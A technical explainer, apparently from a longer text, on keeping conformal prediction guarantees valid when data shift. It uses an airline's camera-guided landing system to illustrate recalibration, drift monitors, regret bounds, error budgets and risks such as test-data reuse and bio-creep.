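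If the mechanic restores the camera to its original position, the airline may be able to reuse the 0.8 m threshold from the first 1,000 landings. A stored threshold applies only to the combination of model, camera alignment, controller and operating conditions for which it was calibrated. If the airline also updated the vision software during the suspension, the errors from those landings no longer describe the camera's performance, even with the mount back in place.

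The airline should still check the threshold on new landings, but the upper bound is poorly suited to testing 0.8 m. The engineers set that threshold to have a miss rate of about 5%, so even a perfectly restored camera would rarely pass a 4% test. They can instead test 1.0 m, the largest error the original controller can safely handle. If only 20 of the 1,000 old errors exceeded 1.0 m, a restored camera should have a miss rate of about 2% at that limit and pass in about 14 days. The airline can then return to the original controller.

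Repeating the test each time would be impractical for conditions that recur often, such as night or fog, so the airline can store a separate threshold for each condition and choose between them before each landing. If it can identify the condition reliably, it needs at least 59 landings in each one for a high-confidence guarantee with a 5% target. To have 95% confidence in all the thresholds at once with five conditions, the union bound requires δ to be 1% for each, which raises the minimum to 90 landings per condition, or 450 in total.

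#### Keeping separate scores for each state

Sun and Yu (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points*, developed a method called CPTC for forecasts that switch between a small number of known states. It is an extension of adaptive conformal inference. A separate model predicts the probability of each state, and every state has its own set of past scores and its own miss-rate setting. For each new case, the method does the following:

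1. Calculate a prediction interval for each possible state from that state's scores and setting.
2. Choose the fewest states whose probabilities add up to at least 1 − α, and combine their intervals.
3. Once the outcome is known, draw one state at random according to the predicted probabilities.
4. Add the new score to that state's set, and adjust its setting depending on whether the combined interval missed.

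Suppose the state model gives fog a probability of 80%, mist 17% and clear weather 3%. With a 5% target miss rate, CPTC combines the intervals for fog and mist. For the aircraft, it uses the larger of the two thresholds, because both apply to the same position estimate. When fog returns after a month of clear weather, CPTC resumes with its old fog scores and setting, whereas ordinary adaptive conformal inference has to readjust after a series of misses.

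Sun and Yu compared the two methods on six datasets with a coverage target of 90%. The forecasts ran for 200 steps on the simulated data, 300 on electricity and traffic, and 60 on the movements of dancing honey bees.

| Dataset | Adaptive coverage | CPTC coverage | Adaptive width | CPTC width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, noisy observations | 89.8% | 90.2% | 3.85 | 3.71 |
| Bouncing ball, noisy motion | 89.4% | 90.5% | 2.27 | 1.76 |
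| Simulated system with three states | 89.9% | 95.0% | 6.40 | 2.45 |
| Traffic | 90.0% | 92.4% | 27.81 | 7.92 |
| Electricity | 89.8% | 91.2% | 45.74 | 139.75 |
| Honey bees | 86.3% | 92.6% | 4.79 | 0.79 |

CPTC exceeded the target on every dataset, but the adaptive method was within one percentage point of the target on all except the honey bee dataset. The methods differed more in interval width. CPTC's intervals were narrower on five datasets, sometimes by more than half. On the electricity dataset, they were about three times as wide as the adaptive method's on average, although widths varied enormously for both methods.

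The method's average coverage is not evidence that it has identified the states correctly. In the first bouncing-ball simulation, which has two states, Sun and Yu made half of the state labels wrong, so the labels were no better than coin flips. Coverage fell only from 90.3% to 90.1% because the adaptive updates kept the overall miss rate near its target, but the average width rose from 3.61 to 3.94. An airline could likewise observe 95% coverage overall while its stored threshold for fog is badly wrong.

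CPTC also guarantees only the long-run share of misses, provided the frequencies of states and predictions are stable. It needs enough cases in each state, and Sun and Yu note that it learns slowly when the states change often or unpredictably. A camera fault that never occurred before has no stored scores, so the airline would have to collect new ones.

### Restarting the monitor

The airline needs a working monitor before it resumes normal operation. If the camera has settled in a new state, the old monitor would eventually raise another alarm about the same change, because it compares new landings with the original 1,000. The monitor needs a new reference set, drawn from the landings that the engineers have accepted as representative, and its wealth should start again at 1.

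#### Why the reference set should stay fixed

A growing reference set can quickly make a new fault look normal. Suppose the set contains 300 landings when the mount slips, and every error after that is larger than all of the first 300. The first new error is the largest in the set, but after 300 new errors, the next one has an average p-value of about 25%, and after 900, about 37.5%. The average approaches 50%, which is its value when nothing has changed.

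Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, call this *test-time contamination*. They avoid it with a fixed reference set and the same correction for sampling error that Liu and colleagues use. If p is the share of reference scores at or below the new score, the simplest form of the bet multiplies the wealth by

1 + η(p − 0.5) − |η|ε, where ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

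Here η is the size and direction of the bet, n is the number of reference scores, and δ is the probability that the allowance for sampling error is too small. On average, the gambler can profit only if the change moves the average rank by more than ε. With δ at 5%, the size of the reference set therefore limits which changes the monitor can detect:

| Reference landings | Smallest detectable shift in the average rank |
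|---|---|
| 59 | 17.7 points |
| 300 | 7.8 points |
| 500 | 6.1 points |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points |
| 4,000 | 2.1 points |

The 59 landings that were enough for a new threshold are thus far too few for this monitor. Shaer and colleagues tested it on photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, using an image classifier's uncertainty as the score. With at least 500 reference scores, it detected changes faster than a monitor with a growing reference set, but not with 100.

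At 40 landings a day, collecting 500 landings takes 12.5 days, or 14.5 days with surveyed positions. If the airline resumes sooner, it can monitor the miss rate by comparing the lower bound from Podkopaev and Ramdas with a fixed limit of 5%. This requires no reference set, but detecting a rise to 10% still takes about 145 landings.

#### Keeping the wealth from shrinking

Like the original monitor, the new one will become slow to detect a change if the distribution stays the same for a long time. Eliades and Papadopoulos prove that, without a change, the wealth tends to zero for any fixed bet other than not betting. A fair bet keeps the average wealth constant but lowers the average of its logarithm.

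To fix this, Eliades and Papadopoulos tried in an earlier study to stop the wealth from falling below a minimum, but found that this invalidates the limit on false alarms, because the gambler keeps the winnings without bearing all the losses. They later used a *cautious* gambler who watches another gambler bet on every case and bets only when the other's wealth is more than 100 times its lowest value in the last 5,000 cases. This decision uses only past results, so each bet is still fair.

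With the λ = 0.8 bet from the first example, eleven landings with a p-value of 0.1 raise the first gambler's wealth to more than 100 times its lowest point. The cautious gambler then starts betting with 1 unit and needs eleven more such landings to reach 100, so the alarm sounds after about 22 bad landings. An ordinary gambler who had already bet through 1,000 quiet landings would need more than 200 bad ones.

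In a simulated dataset that changed every 10,000 cases, this approach reduced one monitor's average delay from 241 cases to 70. In another, where changes were 250,000 cases apart, it reduced the delay from about 6,500 to 830. It did not help every monitor, and some versions still failed to detect any changes in the second dataset. The engineers should therefore test the restarted monitor on simulated faults after a long quiet period, because a test on its first day would not reveal this weakness.

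## What the guarantee means after many recalibrations

Suppose the airline's data change every 30 days, and each time the engineers suspend the guarantee, recalibrate and resume. After about a year they have done this 12 times. Each threshold had a guarantee for its own epoch, but a regulator will want to know what holds for the whole system. The airline could cite its long-run miss rate, the validity of all 12 thresholds, or the share of the year in which a guarantee was in force.

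### The long-run miss rate

A long-run miss rate of 5% is the easiest claim to make, but it can be true of a useless system. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, describe a method that ignores the data. For each case, it returns the empty set with probability α and the set of all possible outcomes otherwise. Only the empty set misses, so the average coverage probability is exactly 1 − α however the data change. On the aircraft, a random 5% of landings would have a threshold that every error exceeds and the rest would have an infinite one, so the controller could never use the bound.

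Even a sensible threshold can be right over a month and too low for the next landing, as Li's simulations of repeated scores showed. Liang and colleagues therefore measure the error at every case. They take the true coverage of the set in use, given all past data, and find its distance from the target. They then add up the expected distances:

regret = Σ E|coverageₜ − (1 − α)|, summed over t from 1 to T.

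For the random method, the distance is 95 percentage points on 5% of landings and 5 points on the rest, an average of 9.5 points. The total distance therefore grows in proportion to the number of landings, even though the long-run miss rate matches its target exactly. The long-run rate is never further from its target than the average distance, so a method with a small average distance must also have a long-run rate close to the target.

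Like Li's reliability gap, this measure counts both too much and too little coverage as errors. An infinite threshold is therefore as far from the aircraft's target as one with a 10% miss rate.

### An algorithm that restarts itself

Liang and colleagues designed an algorithm, DriftOCP, to keep this total small without knowing when the data will change. It divides the data into *stages*, which end when a test detects a change, and divides each stage into *rounds* of 3, 9, 27, 81 cases and so on. It works as follows:

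1. Use one threshold throughout the round.
2. After each case, test for drift. For every starting point in the round, count the misses from there to the present, subtract the number expected at rate α, and divide by the square root of the number of cases.
3. If any result is further from zero than a set level, end the stage. Begin a new one with a round of three cases, and keep the old threshold for that round.
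4. If the round finishes without a detection, compute a new threshold from the scores in that round alone and begin a round three times as long.

The test checks every starting point because a period with too few misses can cancel out a later one with too many. Tripling the length of each round makes the thresholds steadily more precise while conditions are stable. A change too small for the test to detect still affects the threshold once a new round begins.

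DriftOCP never suspends operation, which makes it unsuitable for controlling the aircraft directly. After a restart, it uses the rejected threshold for three more landings. The threshold for the next nine landings is computed from three scores, and if the algorithm takes the largest, expected coverage is 75%. The threshold for the 27 after that is computed from nine scores, with expected coverage of 90%. A forecaster might accept a few dozen poor intervals, but an aircraft should be in its fallback mode during this period.

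#### How the error grows with the number of changes

If the data change abruptly N times in T cases, Liang and colleagues prove that DriftOCP's total error grows no faster than √((N + 1)T), apart from logarithmic factors. A short calculation explains the formula. A threshold based on n scores has a typical coverage error proportional to 1/√n, and adding these errors over an epoch of m cases gives a total proportional to √m. With N + 1 epochs of equal length, the overall total is proportional to

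(N + 1) × √(T/(N + 1)) = √((N + 1)T).

They also prove a matching lower bound. In the worst case, no method that sets thresholds from past scores can achieve slower growth, so a better algorithm could improve only the constant and the logarithmic factors.

Errors are larger on average when changes are frequent. With a 5% target, the typical error after n landings is about 0.22/√n, so the average over an epoch of m landings is about 0.44/√m. The table applies this formula to the aircraft. It assumes that the engineers detect each change immediately and learn the true position after every landing, so real errors would be larger.

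| Time between changes | Landings per epoch | Average coverage error |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 4,800 | 0.6 points |
| 30 days | 1,200 | 1.3 points |
| 7 days | 280 | 2.6 points |
| 2 days | 80 | 4.9 points |

With a change every two days, the average error is about as large as the 5 points from using an infinite threshold on every landing. Operating for more years doesn't reduce the average error if changes keep coming at the same rate, because N grows in proportion to T. To halve the error, the airline would have to cut the rate of changes to a quarter.

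For gradual drift, the bound is √T + K^(1/3) × T^(2/3), again up to logarithmic factors. K is the total drift, which Liang and colleagues measure as the sum of the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances* between successive score distributions. This distance is the largest difference, at any score level, between the shares of the two distributions that fall below that level.

The second term comes from a trade-off in how many old scores to use. A window of w landings has a sampling error of about 0.22/√w, but if the distribution moves by v per landing, the oldest scores are out of date by wv. Suppose a clouding lens moves the distribution by one percentage point every 100 landings. The two errors are then equal at about 170 landings, where each is 1.7 points. When the window is chosen to balance them, each error is proportional to the cube root of v, so if the lens clouded eight times more slowly,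 the error would only halve.

#### What the proof and experiments cover

The proof assumes that successive cases are independent and that the engineers trained the scoring model on separate data. Landings on the same foggy morning violate the first assumption, as does a controller whose threshold affects the next image. A second version, DriftOCP-full, lets the model keep learning from incoming data. It requires that replacing one of m training cases changes any prediction by at most a constant divided by m, which is hard to verify for a neural network.

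The theorem also requires a very high threshold for the drift test, 24√ln(4τ), where τ is the number of the case that starts the round. With the aircraft's 5% target, no run of misses could trigger a restart in the first seven rounds. In the eighth, which begins at landing 3,280, a restart would take more than 6,000 consecutive misses. The theorem describes how the error grows in the long run, and an airline with a few thousand landings can learn little from it about how large the error is.

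Liang and colleagues used a level of 4 in their experiments, which 18 consecutive misses would exceed at a 5% target. They simulated 10,000 independent cases with a 90% coverage target in four settings: noise that jumped twice, noise that grew steadily, a growing bias, and no change. They compared DriftOCP with adaptive conformal inference at five step sizes. Large steps adapted quickly but made the threshold unstable when nothing had changed, and small steps lagged behind sudden changes. The best step size differed between settings, but DriftOCP's total error was comparable to that of the best step size in each setting without retuning. This is good evidence that restarting works on independent data, but the experiments did not test the correlated errors that an airline would expect.

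### Keeping every threshold valid

The airline might instead claim that every threshold it has ever used was valid when the engineers calibrated it. A high-confidence guarantee with δ at 5% does not justify this claim, because each recalibration has up to a 5% chance of setting the threshold too low. With 12 independent recalibrations, the chance of at least one failure can be as high as 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. With 45, it can reach 90%.

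The engineers can prevent this by treating 5% as an *error budget* for the whole life of the system. They allow the kth recalibration a failure probability of

δₖ = 0.05/(k(k + 1)),

which is 2.5% for the first, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third. Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), almost everything cancels when they add up these allowances, and the total never exceeds 5%. By the union bound, the chance that any threshold is ever too low is then at most 5%. The recalibrations need not be independent, but each round's guarantee must hold whatever happened in earlier rounds, which fresh landings make possible.

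The later rounds need more than the usual 59 landings, but the number grows slowly.

| Recalibration | Allowed failure probability | Minimum landings | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 72 | 3.8 days |
| 12th | 0.032% | 157 | 5.9 days |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 239 | 8 days |
| 1,000th | 0.000005% | 328 | 10.2 days |

This is affordable at a 5% target miss rate. At a 0.1% target, the 12th recalibration would need 8,042 landings, or 203 days.

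Error budgets are harder to manage when data collection has a deadline. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied automatic rules for approving updates to medical software. Each proposed update has a maximum waiting time, so a stricter test makes a good update more likely to fail. If the rule has to limit errors forever, it eventually has almost no error budget left and approves hardly any updates, a problem known as *alpha-death*.

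Feng and colleagues avoid this by limiting the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window. A test's share of the budget becomes available again when the test leaves the window. An airline could similarly allow a failure probability of 0.05/12 in every round, which requires 107 landings each time. The chance of a bad threshold would then be at most 5% in any 12 consecutive rounds, but over 120 rounds it could reach 39%. Feng and colleagues conclude that their rules cannot control errors indefinitely without approving far fewer good updates. They suggest a full review by human experts every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

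### How much of the time the guarantee holds

Even if all twelve thresholds are valid, there can be long periods without a guarantee. If a change occurs every 30 days, the monitor takes two days to detect it, and recalibration takes another 3.5 days, the guarantee is in force for 24.5 of those 30 days, or 82% of the time. Stricter targets reduce this share.

| Target miss rate | Recalibration time with δ = 5% | Share of time in force |
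|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5 days | 82% |
| 1% | 9.5 days | 62% |
| 0.1% | 77 days | 0% |

At a 0.1% target, the data change again long before the engineers have enough landings, so the guarantee never returns. If the changes came at random times, averaging one every 30 days, an occasional long gap would let the engineers collect enough landings, but the guarantee would still be in force only about 7% of the time.

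These figures are for the smallest possible samples. The earlier plan of 311 landings gives a better chance of a usable threshold and lowers the share at a 5% target from 82% to 61%.

#### Counting the misses in between

Suppose 30% of camera landings between each change and its alarm are misses. In a 30-day cycle, the aircraft makes 980 camera landings under a valid guarantee, with 49 misses, and 80 more between the change and the alarm, with 24 misses. The miss rate over all 1,060 is 6.9%. If the airline leaves out the 80 landings between the change and the alarm, it can report exactly 5%. That figure is correct for the other 980, but the aircraft relied on the camera for all 1,060.

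The other 140 landings took place in the fallback mode, and the airline has to decide how to count them. Feng (2020) suggests an approach in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*. The method chooses among software updates, can also abstain from making a prediction, and assigns a fixed penalty to each abstention. Feng proves that the average loss, including these penalties, stays below the penalty for one abstention plus a chosen margin, as long as the data change only by a limited amount between time points.

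If the airline counts each fallback landing as a tenth of a miss, its average loss over all 1,200 landings is (49 + 24 + 14)/1,200, or 7.3%. Never using the camera would give 10%, so the airline couldn't lower its average loss by keeping the camera suspended. The result depends heavily on the one-tenth weight, which someone has to justify by comparing the dangers of the two kinds of landing. Feng's proof also wouldn't apply if a knocked camera mount changed the data by more than the assumed limit.

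### How a valid claim can become misleading

An airline can meet these claims as written while the camera system becomes less useful or less safe. For example, it could raise the threshold whenever new data require it but never lower it. Suppose each recalibration uses the largest of 59 errors, and the airline keeps the highest threshold so far. After 12 rounds, its threshold is the largest of 708 errors. Even if conditions were the same each time, that threshold would cover about 99.9% of landings on average instead of 95%.

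The extra coverage uses up the margin below the controller's 1.0 m limit. If one error in 1,000 exceeds 1.0 m, a single sample of 59 has a 6% chance of producing a threshold above the limit. The chance that the highest of 12 such thresholds is above the limit is 51%. The airline could therefore lose the use of a good camera while its observed miss rate was at its lowest.

#### Alarms that seldom sound

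A weak monitor can make a system look more stable than it is. If the airline counts the guarantee as in force until the alarm sounds, a slow monitor looks as good as a fast one, and one that never raises an alarm looks perfect.

| Delay before the alarm | Reported share of time in force | True share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 88% | 82% |
| 15 days | 88% | 38% |
| No alarm | 100% | 0% after the first change |

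To correct the reported share, the airline should estimate when each change happened, for example with Saha and Ramdas's method, and count the guarantee as void from the earliest plausible date. This doesn't help with changes that never triggered an alarm, so the airline also needs to publish how quickly the monitor detects simulated faults, including after a long quiet period.

#### Reusing the same test data

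Engineers may want to reuse a good set of landings after each software update. Suppose they try 20 versions on the same 59 landings and accept the first with no error above 1.0 m. A version whose true rate of errors above 1.0 m is just over 5% has a 4.8% chance of passing. If all 20 versions are this bad and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 63%.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) show in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* that this can happen even if developers learn only whether each update passed. They simulated a developer who tested 50 changes to a model on the same 100 cases. The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. When a change passed, the developer pushed the model further in the same direction.

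Each test had a 10% error rate on its own, but the developer got at least one inferior model approved in 75% of the simulations. By the end, the tests indicated that the model's AUC had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) The simulated developer was trying to exploit the test, so 75% is closer to a worst case than to a typical result.

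The remedy is to reveal only pass or fail and to share one error budget among all the tests. Each test has two possible results, so if the developer adapts to them, there are 2ᵀ − 1 possible models to allow for over T tests. For the airline's 20 versions this is about a million, but the required sample size grows only with the logarithm of that number. With δ at 5% in total, 329 landings are enough to test whether each version's miss rate at 1.0 m is below 5%, if a pass requires no misses. If the engineers stop at the first pass, they need to allow for only 20 versions, and 117 landings are enough. Collecting 59 new landings for each version would take 1,180.

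Feng and colleagues make better use of the budget by passing an approved update's share on to later tests and by allowing for similarities between models. In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 tests, dividing the budget equally led to an average of two approved updates and a final model with an average AUC of 0.75. Their best method averaged 5.5 approved updates and a final AUC of 0.80. The methods ranked in the same order when the task was to predict dangerously low blood pressure from intensive-care records.

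These corrections don't help if the camera mount moves, because the old landings then no longer represent current conditions.

#### Small steps in the wrong direction

A system can also deteriorate through updates that each look acceptable. In drug trials, this is called *bio-creep*. Each new drug may be slightly worse than the one before, and the small losses add up. Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated this for diagnostic software. They measured the software's *sensitivity*, the share of patients with a disease that it detects, and its *specificity*, the share of patients without the disease that it correctly clears. An update could be up to five percentage points worse on one measure if it was better on the other.

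The simulated manufacturer submitted updates that each lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which measure fell. When the rule compared each update only with the latest approved version, both measures fell from about 79% to 72%. Rules that compared each update with every approved version kept both at about 78%.

Comparing every update with the original version also prevented most of the decline in that simulation, but it did worse when the software first improved and then alternated between getting worse and better. Sensitivity and specificity ended at 75%, compared with 80% under the rules that used every approved version. Those rules offer the least protection when conditions change often. In a simulation where such changes often altered which version was better, software updated under one of the rules ended at 63% on both measures, while software that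 never changed was at 77%. These results all come from simulations, so they show how bio-creep can happen but not how common it is in real medical devices.

The airline's thresholds could creep in the same way. If the airline accepts any new threshold up to 10 cm above the last, 12 recalibrations can raise the threshold from 0.8 m to 2.0 m. The controller's fixed 1.0 m limit prevents this, but the permitted conditions can still gradually narrow. Each time the camera gets worse, the airline might switch to a controller that needs slightly lighter wind, until the guarantee covers only a few calm days a year. The airline should compare each new epoch with both the original and the previous one.

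### What a useful record contains

A guarantee that lapses with every change, and is already false before anyone notices, can still be useful if it states its dates, conditions and gaps. The airline can then see when safety depends on the fallback mode, and a regulator can check whether that fallback is good enough. An undated claim such as "the camera is accurate to within 0.8 m on 95% of landings" should be rejected because it doesn't show when the guarantee lapsed. The table lists what a record of a dated guarantee should contain, with invented entries for the 12th epoch.

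| What to record | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Software version, camera alignment, controller and permitted conditions | Version 4.2, realigned mount, original controller, all weather | Defines which landings the claim covers |
| Threshold, target miss rate and δ | 0.9 m, 5%, 0.032% | Reveals a growing threshold or an overspent error budget |
| Calibration landings, how the airline chose them and how often it tested on them | 157 consecutive landings after the alarm, used once | Reveals selection and reuse |
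| Dates of resumption and alarm, and the likely dates of the change | Resumed 3 May, alarm 27 May, change between 24 and 26 May | Separates valid operation from the period before the alarm |
| Landings and misses in each period | 880 with 44 misses before the change, 80 with 24 before the alarm, 240 in fallback | Keeps the worst landings in the total |
| Monitor settings and tests on simulated faults | Alarm at a wealth of 100; typically detects a 30% miss rate within 80 landings | Distinguishes a stable system from a weak monitor |
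| Causes of alarms and failed attempts to resume | Loose mount; one failed trial | Shows whether repairs are working |

The airline should publish an entry for every epoch, including those that ended badly, because reporting only good epochs would bias the record in the same way as reporting only good landings. It should also use the same definitions throughout, so that a change in the reported miss rate reflects a change in the aircraft rather than in how misses are counted.

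A complete record also gives some idea of how long the current guarantee will last. If changes keep arriving at random about once every 30 days, a guarantee that is true today has about a 97% chance of still being true tomorrow. But 12 changes in a year are compatible with a long-run rate of 6 to 21 a year, and new equipment or new routes could alter that rate. The calibration data contain no information about when the next change will come, so they cannot guarantee this forecast.
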